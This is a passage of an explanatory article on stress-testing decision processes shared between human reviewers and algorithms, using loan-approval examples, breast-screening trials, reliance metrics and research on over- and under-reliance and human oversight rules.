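# Stress-testing decisions shared between people and algorithms in organisations

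## What partially automated decisions and stress tests are

A partially automated decision process is a repeated decision in which an algorithm produces a recommendation, score or ranking and a person can change the outcome. Banks use such processes to make lending decisions, employers to shortlist applicants, welfare offices to check claims, and courts and hospitals to assess risk. Companies have also recently begun asking staff to approve actions proposed by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with software tools. The reviewer is the person who decides after seeing the algorithm's output, and an override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation. A stress test examines the reviewer and algorithm together, under conditions the tester chooses because the process may fail in them.

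### One loan application

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan of 15,000 euros. The bank's software collects the applicant's income, existing debts and missed payments as inputs. A statistical model fitted to the bank's past loans uses them to estimate the probability of default at 12%. The bank has set its limit at 10%, so the loan officer's screen shows a recommendation to refuse. She opens the file and sees that the applicant's income fell last year because of parental leave, which has since ended. The model has no field for parental leave. She overrides the recommendation and grants the loan, and over the next three years the bank records whether the applicant repays.

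One repaid loan would not prove her right, since most applicants with a 12% risk repay. The bank can judge her overrides only over many cases, and even then its records are incomplete. If she had refused the loan, nobody would have learned whether this applicant would have repaid it. This problem, where outcomes are known only for cases decided one way, is called selective labels.

### Who holds the last word

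The loan officer works in the simplest arrangement, in which a person approves or rejects every recommendation. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machine-learning models, describes the reviewer's part as a function that takes the case, the machine's output and the reviewer's own expertise, and returns "accept" or "reject". The parental leave enters through the reviewer's expertise. She formally has the final say on every recommendation, but whether she has it in practice depends on how she uses it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if the reviewer accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

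A bank could instead let the algorithm decide the clear cases and pass on the rest. It might grant every loan with a risk below 3%, refuse every loan above 30%, and let the officer decide the others. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024) uses the term "learning to defer" for systems in which the model handles most cases and defers the most uncertain ones to a person. This works only if the system hands those cases over. EDPS points out that a system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway because nobody built a mechanism for calling a person. According to *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), one earlier deferral system was evaluated on historical decisions by people who did not know that they were part of a team with a machine. Such an evaluation cannot show whether people judge differently when they receive only the deferred cases.

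A Swedish trial of breast screening used a milder version, in which the algorithm decided how many radiologists read each case, but at least one always did. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the trial enrolled 105,934 women, and that an AI system scored the mammograms of about half of them from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10. The trial measured interval cancer, which is cancer that comes to light between two screening rounds. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% in AusDoc's headline is the raw relative difference between those rates. HealthDay's headline finding, that the new arrangement was no worse than the old by the trial's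 margin, is safer to rely on. The trial compared whole arrangements, including the people in them.

In another arrangement, the person decides first and sees the advice afterwards. The officer would note "grant" or "refuse", look at the score, then confirm or revise her decision. She keeps the last word and has her own judgement to compare with the score. Research reviewed in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) suggests that this order reduces the acceptance of wrong advice, but that experts who work this way also make less use of advice that is better than their own judgement. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato (2022) saw both effects in a single experiment on clinical images. Participants who committed to an answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They did not take longer, which answers a common objection to the arrangement. Because the change of order reduces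 one error at the risk of increasing another, whether it is worthwhile depends on how serious each error is.

Finally, the algorithm can act as a second reader. Many European screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, and an AI system can replace one of them. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes a version in which the AI's reading counts as the second if it agrees with the first human's, and the case needs no further review. If the two disagree, another human reader decides. The AI can also check cases after the human readers have finished. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, when the AI flagged a woman whom the human readers had cleared, two or three senior readers reviewed the case and decided.

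How much can the choice of arrangement matter, with the same people and the same algorithm? Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the adviser arrangement with a second-reader arrangement on ten data sets, which held over 41,000 human judgements on matters from skin cancer to fake videos. The second-reader arrangement was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points when they pooled the data. The reason lies in the disputed cases:

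| When person and AI disagreed | AI as adviser | Independent tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | person adopted its answer in 34% of cases | tie-breaker sided with it in 71% |
| AI was wrong | person kept the correct answer in 80% of cases | tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer in 47% |

The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains in the first row outweighed the losses in the second. An organisation might still prefer the adviser, despite its lower average, if wrongly accepting a recommendation is far worse than wrongly rejecting one. Using the adviser would also save on staff, since the second-reader arrangement needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues built their second-reader results by recombining judgements that people had made separately. Their tie-breakers did not know they were settling a dispute, whereas an arbitrator in a clinic usually does.

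### Misalignment as a fault of the pairing

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examined, among other things, how live arbitrators use an AI's opinion, with mammograms from 50,000 women at two centres of the British National Health Service. Replacing the second reader with AI left 8,732 cases for arbitration, which 22 readers handled in their usual way. Overall, the arrangement performed no worse than two human readers, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrators correctly rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found before or at the next screening round. These women were sent home even though the AI had flagged them and a qualified reader had followed the normal procedure.

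This is an example of misalignment, which here means a systematic gap between the decisions the organisation wants and those the reviewer and algorithm produce together. A single bad override does not count as misalignment. The gap can exist even if the algorithm does well in its own tests and the reviewers are good at their jobs. To find it, an organisation has to compare joint performance (how well the final decisions meet its goal) with a baseline (what the person alone or the algorithm alone would achieve on the same cases).

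It has four sources:

- The algorithm and the reviewer may pursue different goals, as when the score estimates defaults while the officer's bonus depends on how many loans she grants.
- Over-reliance occurs when a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation in a case that she would have got right alone.
- Under-reliance occurs when she rejects a correct recommendation and decides wrongly.
- Working conditions such as a long queue, a quota or months of routine may change the review itself, so that the same reviewer treats the same recommendation differently.

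Researchers often define over-reliance more loosely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how to measure it, counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. The narrower definition is more useful for finding faults in a pairing. If the officer would have made the same error without the score, the process still failed when she accepted the score, but the score did not cause the error, and hiding the score from her would not help.

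### What a stress test adds to an accuracy test

Before deployment, organisations usually test an algorithm's accuracy on typical cases. They compare its recommendations with the recorded outcomes for a sample of past cases and report an average, without involving a reviewer. A stress test instead evaluates the final decision under conditions the tester chooses, such as wrong recommendations, twice the normal workload, or applicants unlike any in the past data.

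Adding reviewers to the accuracy test would not be enough, because they would see too few wrong recommendations to show how reliably they correct them. Suppose that the algorithm is right in 95% of cases. A reviewer who works through 200 typical cases will meet about ten wrong recommendations. If she corrects seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for her correction rate runs from 35% to 93%, and the bank would learn almost nothing from so wide a range. If the tester places 40 known errors among the ordinary cases and she corrects 28, the interval narrows to between 53% and 83%. Planting such errors, known as seeded errors, is one way to stress the process. Another is Joint Activity Testing, in which people work with recommendations of varying quality.

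Because the testers choose the conditions, the result of a stress test doesn't describe an average day. A test can show that reviewers miss three in ten wrong recommendations, but the bank needs separate data on how often the algorithm is wrong to work out how many bad loans will follow.

Stress testing takes its name and its basic idea from engineering, where a stress is the load on a material. Aircraft makers bend the wings of a test aircraft to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, because thousands of smooth flights would show little about how much more load a wing could take before breaking. Banks applied the same reasoning to their balance sheets. In 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors had the country's 19 largest bank holding companies estimate their losses in a recession deeper than forecasters then expected, and used the estimates to decide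 which of them needed more capital. Good results in an ordinary year would not have shown this. In a partially automated decision, the test is of a person's judgement, which is harder to test than a wing because people learn, get tired and notice that they are being tested.

### Where the ideas come from

The oldest strand of research compared people's predictions with those of formulas. The psychologist Paul Meehl asked which were better in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), with examples such as whether a prisoner would break parole. About 20 comparisons existed by then, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in every one, according to Grove and Meehl (1996) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Their later count covered 136 studies. The formula was clearly ahead in 64,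 the two were about equal in another 64, and the expert was ahead in 8, although the experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that this result follows almost by definition from the way Meehl framed the contest. There are few possible outcomes, the data are fixed, and predictions are scored by their average over many cases. Among cases with identical data, the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs, and a statistical formula estimates that frequency. An expert can beat a good formula only by knowing a relevant fact outside the data. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. The applicant's parental leave is also a fact of this kind, and overrides are worth having to the extent that reviewers spot real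 facts like these more often than they imagine them.

Meehl compared the person alone with the formula alone. Grove and Meehl insisted that nobody can "use both" when the person and the formula disagree about an applicant to dental school, since the school must either admit or reject him. A partially automated process leaves that choice to a reviewer, and the 136 studies do not measure how well reviewers make it.

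Engineers met the same problem in factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including monitoring the machine. The company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it, which she called "an impossible task". Even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for much longer than half an hour, and the skills they need to take over fade while the machine does the work. She also named two limits that apply to any stress test. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and artificially raising the machine's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them distrust it. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) examined case studies from three technology-dependent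 fields to see where her ironies persisted.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined four terms for how people use automation and what goes wrong. "Use" is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, and "disuse" is neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. "Abuse" is when managers and designers automate a function without regard to the effect on human performance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, described misuse and disuse as "flawed partnerships" and gave an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. In decisions about individual cases, the corresponding failures are over-reliance and under-reliance.

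All this work treats person and machine as parts of one system. Bainbridge took the point from Bibby and colleagues, who wrote in 1975 that "automated systems still are man-machine systems". Punzi and colleagues define the machine and the human as subsystems and apply the measure of performance to the whole. Practice has been slower to change, and Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues complain in *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making* that computer scientists have often assumed the interaction between the two to be unproblematic or a subject for other fields. In medicine, at least, some evaluators now assume that the interaction matters. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, researchers tested a retinal-screening AI together with human readers and arbitration, on the ground that the AI's accuracy alone does not capture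 how it functions among several readers.

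## How to measure a person and an algorithm together

To measure how well a reviewer and an algorithm decide together, an organisation needs three results from the same cases: how often the reviewer is correct alone, how often the algorithm's recommendation is correct, and how often the reviewer's final decision is correct after seeing the recommendation. It can then compare the third result with each of the first two.

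*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes "human augmentation", where the pair does better than the person alone, from "human-AI synergy", where it does better than both the person alone and the algorithm alone. Which comparison matters depends on the organisation's alternatives. If it could let the algorithm decide without review, using a pair that does better than the person but worse than the algorithm makes its decisions worse, and it also has to pay the reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the standard where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. They also see a case for keeping people who are less accurate on average but prevent rare and very harmful errors, a benefit that a count of correct decisions would not show.

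### One thousand loan applications

Suppose a bank tests its loan officers and its model on 1,000 past applications for which it knows the right decision. (Selective labels make such a set hard to assemble.) The officers first decide without the model's recommendation, then see it and decide again. When the recommendation matches their first decision, they keep that decision. When it differs, they switch to it in 60% of the cases where it is correct, and keep their own decision in 30% of the cases where it is wrong.

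| Who is right alone | Cases | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 700 | 700 |
| Only the model | 150 | 90 |
| Only the officer | 100 | 30 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 |

The officers alone would get 800 cases right (700 + 100), and the model alone would get 850 (700 + 150). Together they get 820. The bank could truthfully report either that the model improved its officers' decisions by two percentage points or that the officers made the model's decisions three points worse.

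The average also combines two opposite effects. On the 850 cases where the model is right, its recommendation raises the officers' accuracy from 82% to 93%. On the 150 where it is wrong, which are the errors the bank employs officers to catch, their accuracy falls from 67% (100 cases) to 20% (30 cases). *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), which proposes a framework for stress tests, distinguishes how a person uses advice from whether she still decides well when the advice is wrong. A reviewer who resists all advice would do well on the 150 cases but would miss the corrections she needed on the other 850.

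Even with 1,000 cases, some of these differences are uncertain. The recommendation corrected 90 decisions and spoiled 70, a net gain of 20 over the unaided officers. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5 cases to a gain of 45, so the bank could not be sure that the model had helped its officers. The aided officers' shortfall against the model alone is clearer, at between 12 and 48 cases. Where the recommendation was wrong, the fall from 100 correct decisions to 30 is too large to be due to chance.

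### The same officers under stress

Suppose the bank repeats the test with applications from a recession, when the model is wrong more often. The model and the officer are both right on 560 cases, only the model on 140, only the officer on 200, and neither on 100. The officers still accept 60% of the 140 correct recommendations, which gives 84 correct decisions, and resist 30% of the 200 wrong ones, which gives 60. The pair gets 560 + 84 + 60 = 704 cases right. The officers alone would have got 760, so showing them the recommendation now leads to 56 fewer correct decisions.

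The number of cases where the model could mislead the officers has doubled, while the number where it could help them has hardly changed. The officers themselves have not become more gullible. A bank that had tested only ordinary applications would have seen a small gain from the model and had no warning of this loss.

How well would the officers have to use the recommendations to justify their part in the process? Let *a* be the share of needed correct recommendations that they accept, and *s* the share of wrong ones that they resist when they could have corrected them. On the ordinary applications, the pair gets 700 + 150*a* + 100*s* cases right. To match the model's 850, the officers need

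150*a* + 100*s* = 150.

If officers still resist only 30% of the wrong recommendations, they must accept 80% of the correct ones. If they still accept 60% of the correct ones, they must resist 60% of the wrong ones, double the current 30%. Accepting everything (*a* = 1, *s* = 0) also satisfies the equation, because officers who approve every recommendation reproduce the model's decisions. Review can be worth the officers' time only above this line.

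Resisting wrong recommendations matters more as the algorithm gets worse. In the recession the officers outperform the algorithm, so the pair has to match the officers' 760, which requires 140*a* + 200*s* = 200. At an acceptance rate of 60%, the officers would have to resist 58% of the wrong recommendations just to do as well as they do alone.

Real reviewers may have quite different rates of acceptance and resistance. Berger and colleagues found 34% acceptance and 80% resistance for the adviser arrangement. At those rates, the officers would get 831 ordinary cases right, close to the 820 in the example, but 768 in the recession, 64 more than in the example. A test that measured only joint accuracy on ordinary cases would barely distinguish the two teams.

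### The two reliance rates

The shares *a* and *s* have formal names. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced them as a pair because a single measure of how often people follow advice cannot distinguish good advice from bad. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas, which in words are as follows:

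- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** takes the cases where the person's initial decision was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which her final decision is right. In the example it is 90/150, or 60%.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** takes the cases where her initial decision was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which her final decision is still right. In the example it is 30/100, or 30%.

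The remaining 60 cases under RAIR are under-reliance, and the remaining 70 under RSR are over-reliance in the narrow sense.

Both rates require the person to make an initial decision before she sees the advice. Schemmer and colleagues argue that without one, nobody can tell whether she followed a correct recommendation because she recognised it as correct or because she had already reached the same answer. They also see an ethical difference between advice that leads a person to abandon a right answer and advice that only fails to correct a wrong one. They leave out all cases where the initial decision and the advice agree, because keeping the shared answer reveals nothing about reliance, and abandoning it means she relied on neither her own judgement nor the advice.

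Questionnaires are no substitute for observing decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the advice (r = 0.43), explaining about 18% of the variation between participants in how often they did so. Even an accurate self-report would cover only how often a person follows advice, not whether the advice is right.

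Requiring an initial decision has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent decision before the recommendation appears, and that people who have made one may be reluctant to change it. Fogliato's experiment suggests that if a bank's officers normally see the score at once, a test that requires an initial decision may show a higher resistance rate than the bank will get in daily work.

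The bank can avoid this by randomly hiding the recommendation from some officers and showing it to others from the start. Comparing the two groups would give the bank all three totals and the fall in accuracy from 67% to 20% where the model is wrong. It would not give RAIR and RSR directly, because nobody would know which cases a particular officer would have got right alone. The totals and the fall in accuracy are usually enough to decide whether to deploy the model, but the rates are more useful for working out what to change.

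### What an override log can and cannot reveal

Many organisations already record how often reviewers depart from the recommendation. In the example, the bank's log would contain 90 overrides in 1,000 cases. Of these overrides, 30 were right and 60 were wrong. The officers followed the model in the other 910 cases, including the 50 where both were wrong from the start.

The override rate alone is almost no guide to the quality of the decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds. The final decisions are all correct if people override the AI exactly where it is wrong, but only a third are correct if they override it only where it is right.

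Accuracy alone can mislead as well. Schoeffer and colleagues split final accuracy into two parts: correct recommendations that people followed (790 cases in the example) and wrong ones that they overrode (30 cases). They warn that a change to the process can raise accuracy solely by making people follow more recommendations. If the bank redesigned its screen and the officers began to accept every recommendation, accuracy would rise from 82% to 85%, but the errors they caught would fall from 30 to zero. A manager who watched only accuracy would count the new screen as a success, although the bank no longer had any effective review.

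### Why studies of reliance are hard to compare

Raees and Papangelis examined how 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, measured reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 some rate of over-reliance, but only eight a rate of under-reliance. Ten used RAIR and nine RSR. The definitions behind these names differ enough to change the conclusion. Applied to the bank's ordinary cases, some common measures give these results:

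| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: final decisions that match the recommendation | 910 of 1,000 | 91% |
| Switching: disputes in which the officer adopted the recommendation | 160 of 250 | 64% |
| Accuracy in disputes | 120 of 250 | 48% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of all wrong recommendations | 120 of 150 | 80% |
| Over-reliance, as a share of wrong recommendations that the officer could have corrected | 70 of 100 | 70% |
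| Over-reliance, as a share of all disputes | 70 of 250 | 28% |

The same officers thus over-rely in 80%, 70% or 28% of cases, depending on the measure. The 80% includes the 50 cases that the officers would have got wrong without the model. The denominator of the 28% includes 150 disputes in which the officers could not over-rely, because the model was right.

The figures rest on three views of what counts as appropriate reliance. Ten of the experiments used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which people should follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, whatever they thought beforehand. Another ten used the view of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the final decision helped or harmed. Its labels are confusing, because giving up a wrong answer for correct advice is appropriate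 reliance under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

"Appropriate reliance" can mean different things. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) it is the accuracy of the final decision, and participants saw the AI's recommendation before making any decision of their own. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. When the advice was wrong, however, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, so the gain did not come from catching more errors.

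Reporting the two rates separately also shows trade-offs that a combined score can hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide (1.0% to 24.6% for the loss in RSR), but a bank worried about wrong recommendations would want to know about this loss even if average accuracy stayed the same.

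The absolute rates from such experiments are a poor guide to what a particular organisation will find. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and seven used a simulated AI. An experienced loan officer may know more about the cases than these participants and have more to lose from a mistake.

### Relying the wrong amount, or on the wrong cases

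Suppose that the bank has found its officers to be worse than the model. Should it tell them to follow the model more often, or help them to recognise its errors? Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to decide. They compare real people with an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the algorithm's answer, and has only to choose between the two answers. Their calculation needs four scores:

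- R₀, the baseline, is what the rational decision-maker would achieve if she had to follow the same party on every case. It equals the better of the person alone and the algorithm alone.
- R, the benchmark, is what she would achieve by choosing case by case with all the information available.
- Rₘ is the best she could achieve if, in disputes, she had to accept the algorithm's answer exactly as often as the real people do.
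- B is what the real people achieve.

The difference Δ = R − R₀ is the most that the pairing could add to the better party's score. Guo and colleagues call (R − Rₘ)/Δ the reliance loss, which comes from relying on advice too much or too little. The discrimination loss, (Rₘ − B)/Δ, comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Because the scores are payoffs, an organisation can weight each kind of error by its actual consequences instead of counting all errors equally.

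Assume for the moment that a perfectly rational officer could work out from the file who is right in every dispute. The bank's results then divide as follows, in numbers of cases:

| | Ordinary cases | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Better party alone (R₀) | 850 | 760 |
| Best choice in every dispute (R) | 950 | 900 |
| Best choice at the officers' own acceptance rate (Rₘ) | 940 | 816 |
| Actual result (B) | 820 | 704 |
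| Lost by relying the wrong amount (R − Rₘ) | 10 | 84 |
| Lost by relying on the wrong cases (Rₘ − B) | 120 | 112 |

On the ordinary cases, the officers accept the model's answer in 64% of disputes, when the ideal is 60%. The bank loses 10 correct decisions to this slight excess and another 120 because the officers misjudge which recommendations to accept. If they settled each dispute by lottery, with a 64% chance of accepting the model's answer, they would make 832 correct decisions on average, compared with their actual 820. General advice to trust the model less would gain the bank very little on these cases. It would help much more in the recession, when the officers accept 66% of disputed recommendations and the ideal is 41%.

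The diagnosis depends on what the officers could have known. If nothing in the files indicates who is right, a rational officer would follow the model in every ordinary dispute, because the model is right in 150 of the 250. The ideal acceptance rate would then be 100%, and officers who accept 64% would be relying on the model too little. This helps explain a contradiction that Guo and colleagues find in earlier research. A team that performs better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little, yet when researchers counted the errors, most came from accepting wrong advice.

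The method's weak point is estimating what people could have known. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, a calculation based on the recorded outcomes treats the rational decision-maker as if they had known those outcomes in advance. Guo and colleagues therefore use the result as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and test those choices on data they had set aside. A bank could do the same if it had enough disputes in each group.

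A reanalysis of three published experiments included one by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained little from their opinions, so better reliance on the AI could not have produced much synergy. The reanalysis also found that participants lost less through poor discrimination when they saw the AI's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap explaining its answer.

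Bansal and colleagues had instead chosen an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered questions from an American law school admission test. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not helped because people relied on the AI too much. People did accept its answers more often than was ideal, but Guo and colleagues found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people see where the AI is likely to fail, since changing how much people trust it overall would recover little of the loss.

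In the third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. They did better when they stated a probability than when they answered yes or no. The response format can therefore change the measured joint performance, so a bank whose officers must grant or refuse loans should have them do the same in the test.

### What pairs have achieved in experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments that measured all three quantities. The 74 papers they selected from 5,126 described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

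On average, the pairs did clearly better than unaided people (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The bank's pair showed the same pattern on ordinary cases. Tests found no sign of publication bias in the comparison with the better party, but they suggested that studies showing a gain over unaided people were more likely to be published, so the 0.64 may be too high.

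The results varied enormously between experiments, and three comparisons account for some of the variation:

| Experiments in which | g against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People chose between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People created content, such as text or images | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
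| Designers gave person and AI separate sub-tasks | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

Partially automated decisions are choices between fixed options, so the negative average applies to them. The figure for separate sub-tasks comes from only three experiments, and the true effect could be a loss. Showing people an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference.

Results differ most between pairs in which the person was stronger and pairs in which the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at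 a task are also good at judging when to trust an adviser on it. This is plausible, but average accuracy for the person, the AI and the pair cannot confirm it, because these averages don't show how often people accepted correct advice or resisted wrong advice.

The positive figure does not mean that reviewers will cope when their algorithm deteriorates. It comes from comparing different experiments, whereas the officers in the recession had begun to outperform the model without changing how they used it. Laboratory tasks can also show only so much about working organisations, and the results vary too much for the averages to predict what will happen in a particular bank or hospital. The averages do undermine the assumption that combining a person and an algorithm will normally produce better results than either alone.

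The search for these studies ended in June 2023, and most of the systems in them were not generative AI (which includes language models). The same three researchers have since published a synthesis restricted to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), which draws on 420 papers with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, this shortfall shrinks to −0.20. The intervals for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall is larger or smaller with the newer systems.

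In the new data, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people, contrary to the earlier finding, as was dividing the work between person and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the studies also differ in other ways, so they treat such associations as hypotheses for future experiments.

AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the synthesis measured the AI alone, which is necessary for a comparison with the better party. The other 397 cannot show whether people improved on the AI's performance or made it worse.

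## Why organisations deploy without measuring the combined result

To measure joint performance as described above, a bank's officers have to decide 1,000 applications twice, first without the model's recommendation and then with it. If the first decision takes 15 minutes and the second takes five, the test takes 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of one officer's time. A computer can test the model alone in a few minutes, because the applications and their outcomes are already on file. Whenever the developer changes the model, the bank can repeat the computer's test overnight, but measuring joint performance again would take another eight weeks of an officer's time.

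The developer also has no reviewers of its own to test. A company that sells a scoring model to 40 banks may hold data on millions of past loans, but the loan officers who use the model work for the banks and differ in training, caseload and authority. The company therefore reports the model's accuracy, which it can measure. Public rules have reinforced this habit. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) found that several existing or proposed rules, including Canada's and Washington State's, required agencies or vendors to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness in advance, but none of them required testing the algorithm together with the people who would use it.

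The buyer could test the combined result, but often nobody there is responsible for it. If a data team answers for the model and a lending department for its officers, each can blame the other when loans go bad. Green describes such a dispute in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people operating it. The police chief later blamed the investigators too, insisting that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although by his own estimate the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Nobody in this account had the job of finding out beforehand how many false matches officers would catch.

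Ordinary records cannot replace measuring the combined result, because they rarely include what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have reached the same conclusion independently in nearly all of those cases, or they may have stopped forming their own view. Without a record of their initial assessments, nobody can tell afterwards which happened.

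### The reviewer as an untested safeguard

An organisation may also skip the test because it already counts the reviewer as a safeguard. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect thorough testing if they expect human checks to catch errors. Its 2025 paper lists mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including seven about how people and systems interact.

Two of these are that automation does not influence the reviewer's judgement and that a decision is not automated as long as a person supervises it. In 2017, Durham police in England began using a tool called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation but, according to EDPS, frequently followed the tool. This is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as the 95% in Spain. EDPS still gives sensible advice, which is that an organisation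 whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. A bank would then assume that every error of the model becomes an error in lending until a test shows otherwise.

Two more assumptions are that the reviewer has the authority and the means to override the algorithm. Polish employment offices had problems with both between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A laboratory test with the same advisers and algorithm could easily have missed these problems, because the testers would have told the advisers to change any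 category they thought was wrong.

EDPS's own example of missing authority fits less well. In 2020 the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The people who lacked authority were an external advisory group, who could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm and did not review individual grades.

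The remaining three assumptions are about results. One is that a person and a machine work better together than either does alone. This was not true on average in the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues. Another is that explanations improve oversight. EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their choices became less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

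Finally, organisations assume that human review can make up for a system's defects. According to the EDPS, the provider of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, relied on doctors to catch its mistakes, but many of them lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. This assumption probably does the most to discourage testing. An organisation that holds it will treat the reviewer as the safeguard against a known weakness in the algorithm, although that weakness is a reason to test how well the reviewer copes with it.

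The EDPS gathered these assumptions from research and individual cases. It did not survey organisations, so its list is better evidence of how organisations come to skip measuring the combined result than of how many do.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green found the same confidence in reviewers in law and official policy. He collected 41 documents that deal with human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American tools for assessing risk in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by what they ask of the person:

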